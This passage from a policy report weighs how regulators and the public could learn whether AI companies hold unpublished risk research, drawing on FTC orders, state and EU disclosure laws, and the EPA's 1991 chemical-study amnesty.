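Answers to these questions could distinguish most of the five states behind a company's silence. Full answers would have exposed a project like Meta's Mercury, which had a start date, a pilot result and no final report. They would reveal less about motive, because the FTC asked companies why they rejected safety measures but not why they left research unpublished. The FTC might still learn the reason from drafts and chat messages, which its definition of a document includes. But for research, a company has to produce only enough documents to show what it did, so it could leave out those that show the argument over whether to publish.

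Even this order has gaps. The request for employees' concerns goes back only to January 2022. The request for research has no time limit but covers only research on the companies' chatbot products. Gretchen Krueger's 2020 tests predated ChatGPT, so OpenAI could arguably omit them and the memos about them from both answers without saying anything false.

The public can read the FTC's questions but not each company's answers. The FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, and to give a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything else marked confidential. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that companies can ask the FTC to limit or cancel such an order, that the FTC can go to court if they don't comply, and that the process usually ends in a staff report. The public might learn from such a report that four of the seven companies had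 measured emotional dependence, but not which four. That would be very useful as a base rate but would not settle the question for any one company.

OpenAI published its estimates of distress among its users in October 2025. Answers to the FTC's orders were due late that month, if the FTC served the orders as soon as it announced them. The timing may be a coincidence, since OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and had been changing how ChatGPT responds to distress. But the orders may have contributed, because a company that has to give a figure to a regulator gains less by keeping it from everyone else.

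### The 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

After its study of companion chatbots, the FTC began an investigation that could lead to a lawsuit. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

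Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency would not say who. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

Outsiders know that the subpoenas exist and roughly what they cover, mostly from a person familiar with them. They can't tell from this whether a company must hand over research on risks that have not yet caused an incident. Even a request for every document about the Hugging Face break-in could miss a study of how users come to depend on a chatbot.

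Testimony could fill some of the gaps that documents leave. An investigator who finds a draft report with no final version can ask an executive under oath what happened to it, and can follow up if the answer is vague. If the case reaches court, some of the answers may become public, as Meta's documents did, but they may not if the FTC settles or drops the case.

The subpoenas themselves provide almost no evidence that either company suppressed a finding, because the break-ins were public and the FTC had reason to investigate them regardless of what the companies had studied.

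### What the disclosure laws cover

Subpoenas depend on a regulator deciding to issue them, but California, New York and the European Union have created rules that require the largest AI developers to report on some risks without being asked.

| Rules | What developers reveal about risk assessments | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, with results, when they release a new frontier model. Separate summaries for models they use internally | The public, for released models. The state's Office of Emergency Services, for internal use | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
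| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same as California, after amendments that the governor negotiated | The public and a new state office | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A detailed report on each model's systemic risks, including evaluation results | The EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary only where it is needed to manage the risk | Voluntary, published in July 2025. The EU's timetable let the Commission enforce the underlying AI Act on these models from 2 August 2026 |

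For the risks they cover, these rules make it harder for a developer to leave them unstudied or suppress its findings, because it has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk and summarise what it found. California also requires the company to report assessments of models that it uses only internally, which is relevant to the models in the Axios report. But those summaries go to the state, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

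California's rule on redactions is unusually helpful to outsiders. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full version for five years. A labelled redaction shows that the material exists and why the company says it withheld it. That reason may be false, but a court could later check it against the full version.

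These rules mostly don't cover unwelcome research outside the required assessments. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon. Distress among hundreds of thousands of people in separate conversations is not a single incident. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 without ever mentioning a study showing that its chatbot made users lonelier.

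The European code is broader. It lists four risks that developers must always assess, including large-scale harmful manipulation, and requires them to look for others. A study of emotional dependence might belong in the report, but the developer first decides whether the risk is systemic. The AI Act also lets the Commission request further information, so an official who suspected such a study existed could ask for it.

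SB 53 also bars companies from publishing materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it says it has found no sign of such danger when its files contain one. The rule does not penalize a company for staying silent about other harms.

The law's protection for whistleblowers has similar limits. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself. A data analyst who found that a chatbot worsened eating disorders would have to rely on other laws. The Right to Warn signatories had complained that ordinary protections apply only to reports of illegal conduct, and this law partly addresses that complaint. AIWI credits their letter with influencing the law.

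### An amnesty for unreported chemical studies

Chemical regulation provides rare evidence of how common each pattern was across a whole industry. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that companies probably still held studies they should have reported under its substantial-risk rule, and offered them a one-time amnesty.

According to the EPA (1991), companies had told the agency that its penalties were so high that they discouraged firms from auditing old studies and reporting what they found. A company that searched its files could discover years of violations that might otherwise never be caught. The EPA therefore invited companies to audit their files and hand over anything reportable, in return for set penalties with a maximum for each company.

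The programme is usually said to include more than 10,000 studies. Companies knew, or could have known, about all of this evidence while the regulator and the public did not.

The amnesty is excellent evidence that many studies went unreported but much weaker evidence of why, so that number is not a count of suppressed findings. Some companies may have honestly judged a result too minor to report, and others may have filed it and forgotten it. The limit on penalties probably also encouraged companies to hand over doubtful cases, because a company that had reached the maximum could add another study at no extra cost.

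Over the same period, many common chemicals appeared to have no studies at all. In 1984 the National Academies published an assessment of toxicity testing based on a sample of 675 substances, 100 of which experts examined in detail. Of seven categories, ordinary commercial chemicals were the worst tested and drugs the best, but even among drugs, only about 18% had been tested enough for a reasonably complete assessment of their hazards. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favours stronger regulation, cites two studies of chemicals made in large volumes. The 1984 study found a minimum set of data for 22% of them, and in 1998 the EPA found a full set of basic toxicity information for only 7% and no such information for 43%.

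The EPA's later testing programme covered about 2,800 such chemicals, so 43% would be roughly 1,200 with no toxicity information.

These surveys have the same weakness as a search of an AI company's publications. Environmental Defense, the campaign group behind the report *Toxic Ignorance*, said it had judged the gaps as far as it could "in the public record". In that survey, an untested chemical looked the same as one whose maker had tested it without publishing the results.

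The EPA published the 43% figure after companies had handed over their studies in the biggest known release of hidden research, so large gaps remained even then. That suggests many of the chemicals really were untested, but doesn't prove it, because companies had to report only evidence of substantial risk and could have kept thousands of reassuring or inconclusive studies in their files.

In one early review, about half of the notices for new chemicals contained no toxicity data. The law required companies to submit whatever data they had, but did not require them to carry out any tests.

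A better way to separate the patterns came in late 1998, when the EPA, Environmental Defense and the chemical industry's trade association launched a voluntary programme to fill the gaps. Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012), in *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals*, describe how companies submitted either existing information or results from new animal tests. If a company could fill a gap from its own files, the research already existed, but if it had to run a new test, the question had probably gone unstudied. Some of the existing information came from other sources, such as published papers, so researchers would have to check each result's source before using the programme to calculate a base rate.

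The chemical figures can't be turned into a single probability for AI companies, because the amnesty counted studies while the surveys counted chemicals, and one chemical may have dozens of studies. AI companies also collect far more evidence in the ordinary course of business, so they may have relatively more unpublished results and fewer untested risks. But the figures are a good reason not to start with a strong presumption either way, since chemical companies were withholding thousands of studies in the same years that they were selling hundreds of products nobody appeared to have tested.

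A regulator could try the same exercise with AI by asking every large developer to search its files for research on a list of harms and report what it found by a fixed date. But the regulator would have less to offer in return. The EPA could waive the penalties companies faced for breaking a reporting law, and no such law exists for most of the harms that AI products may cause.
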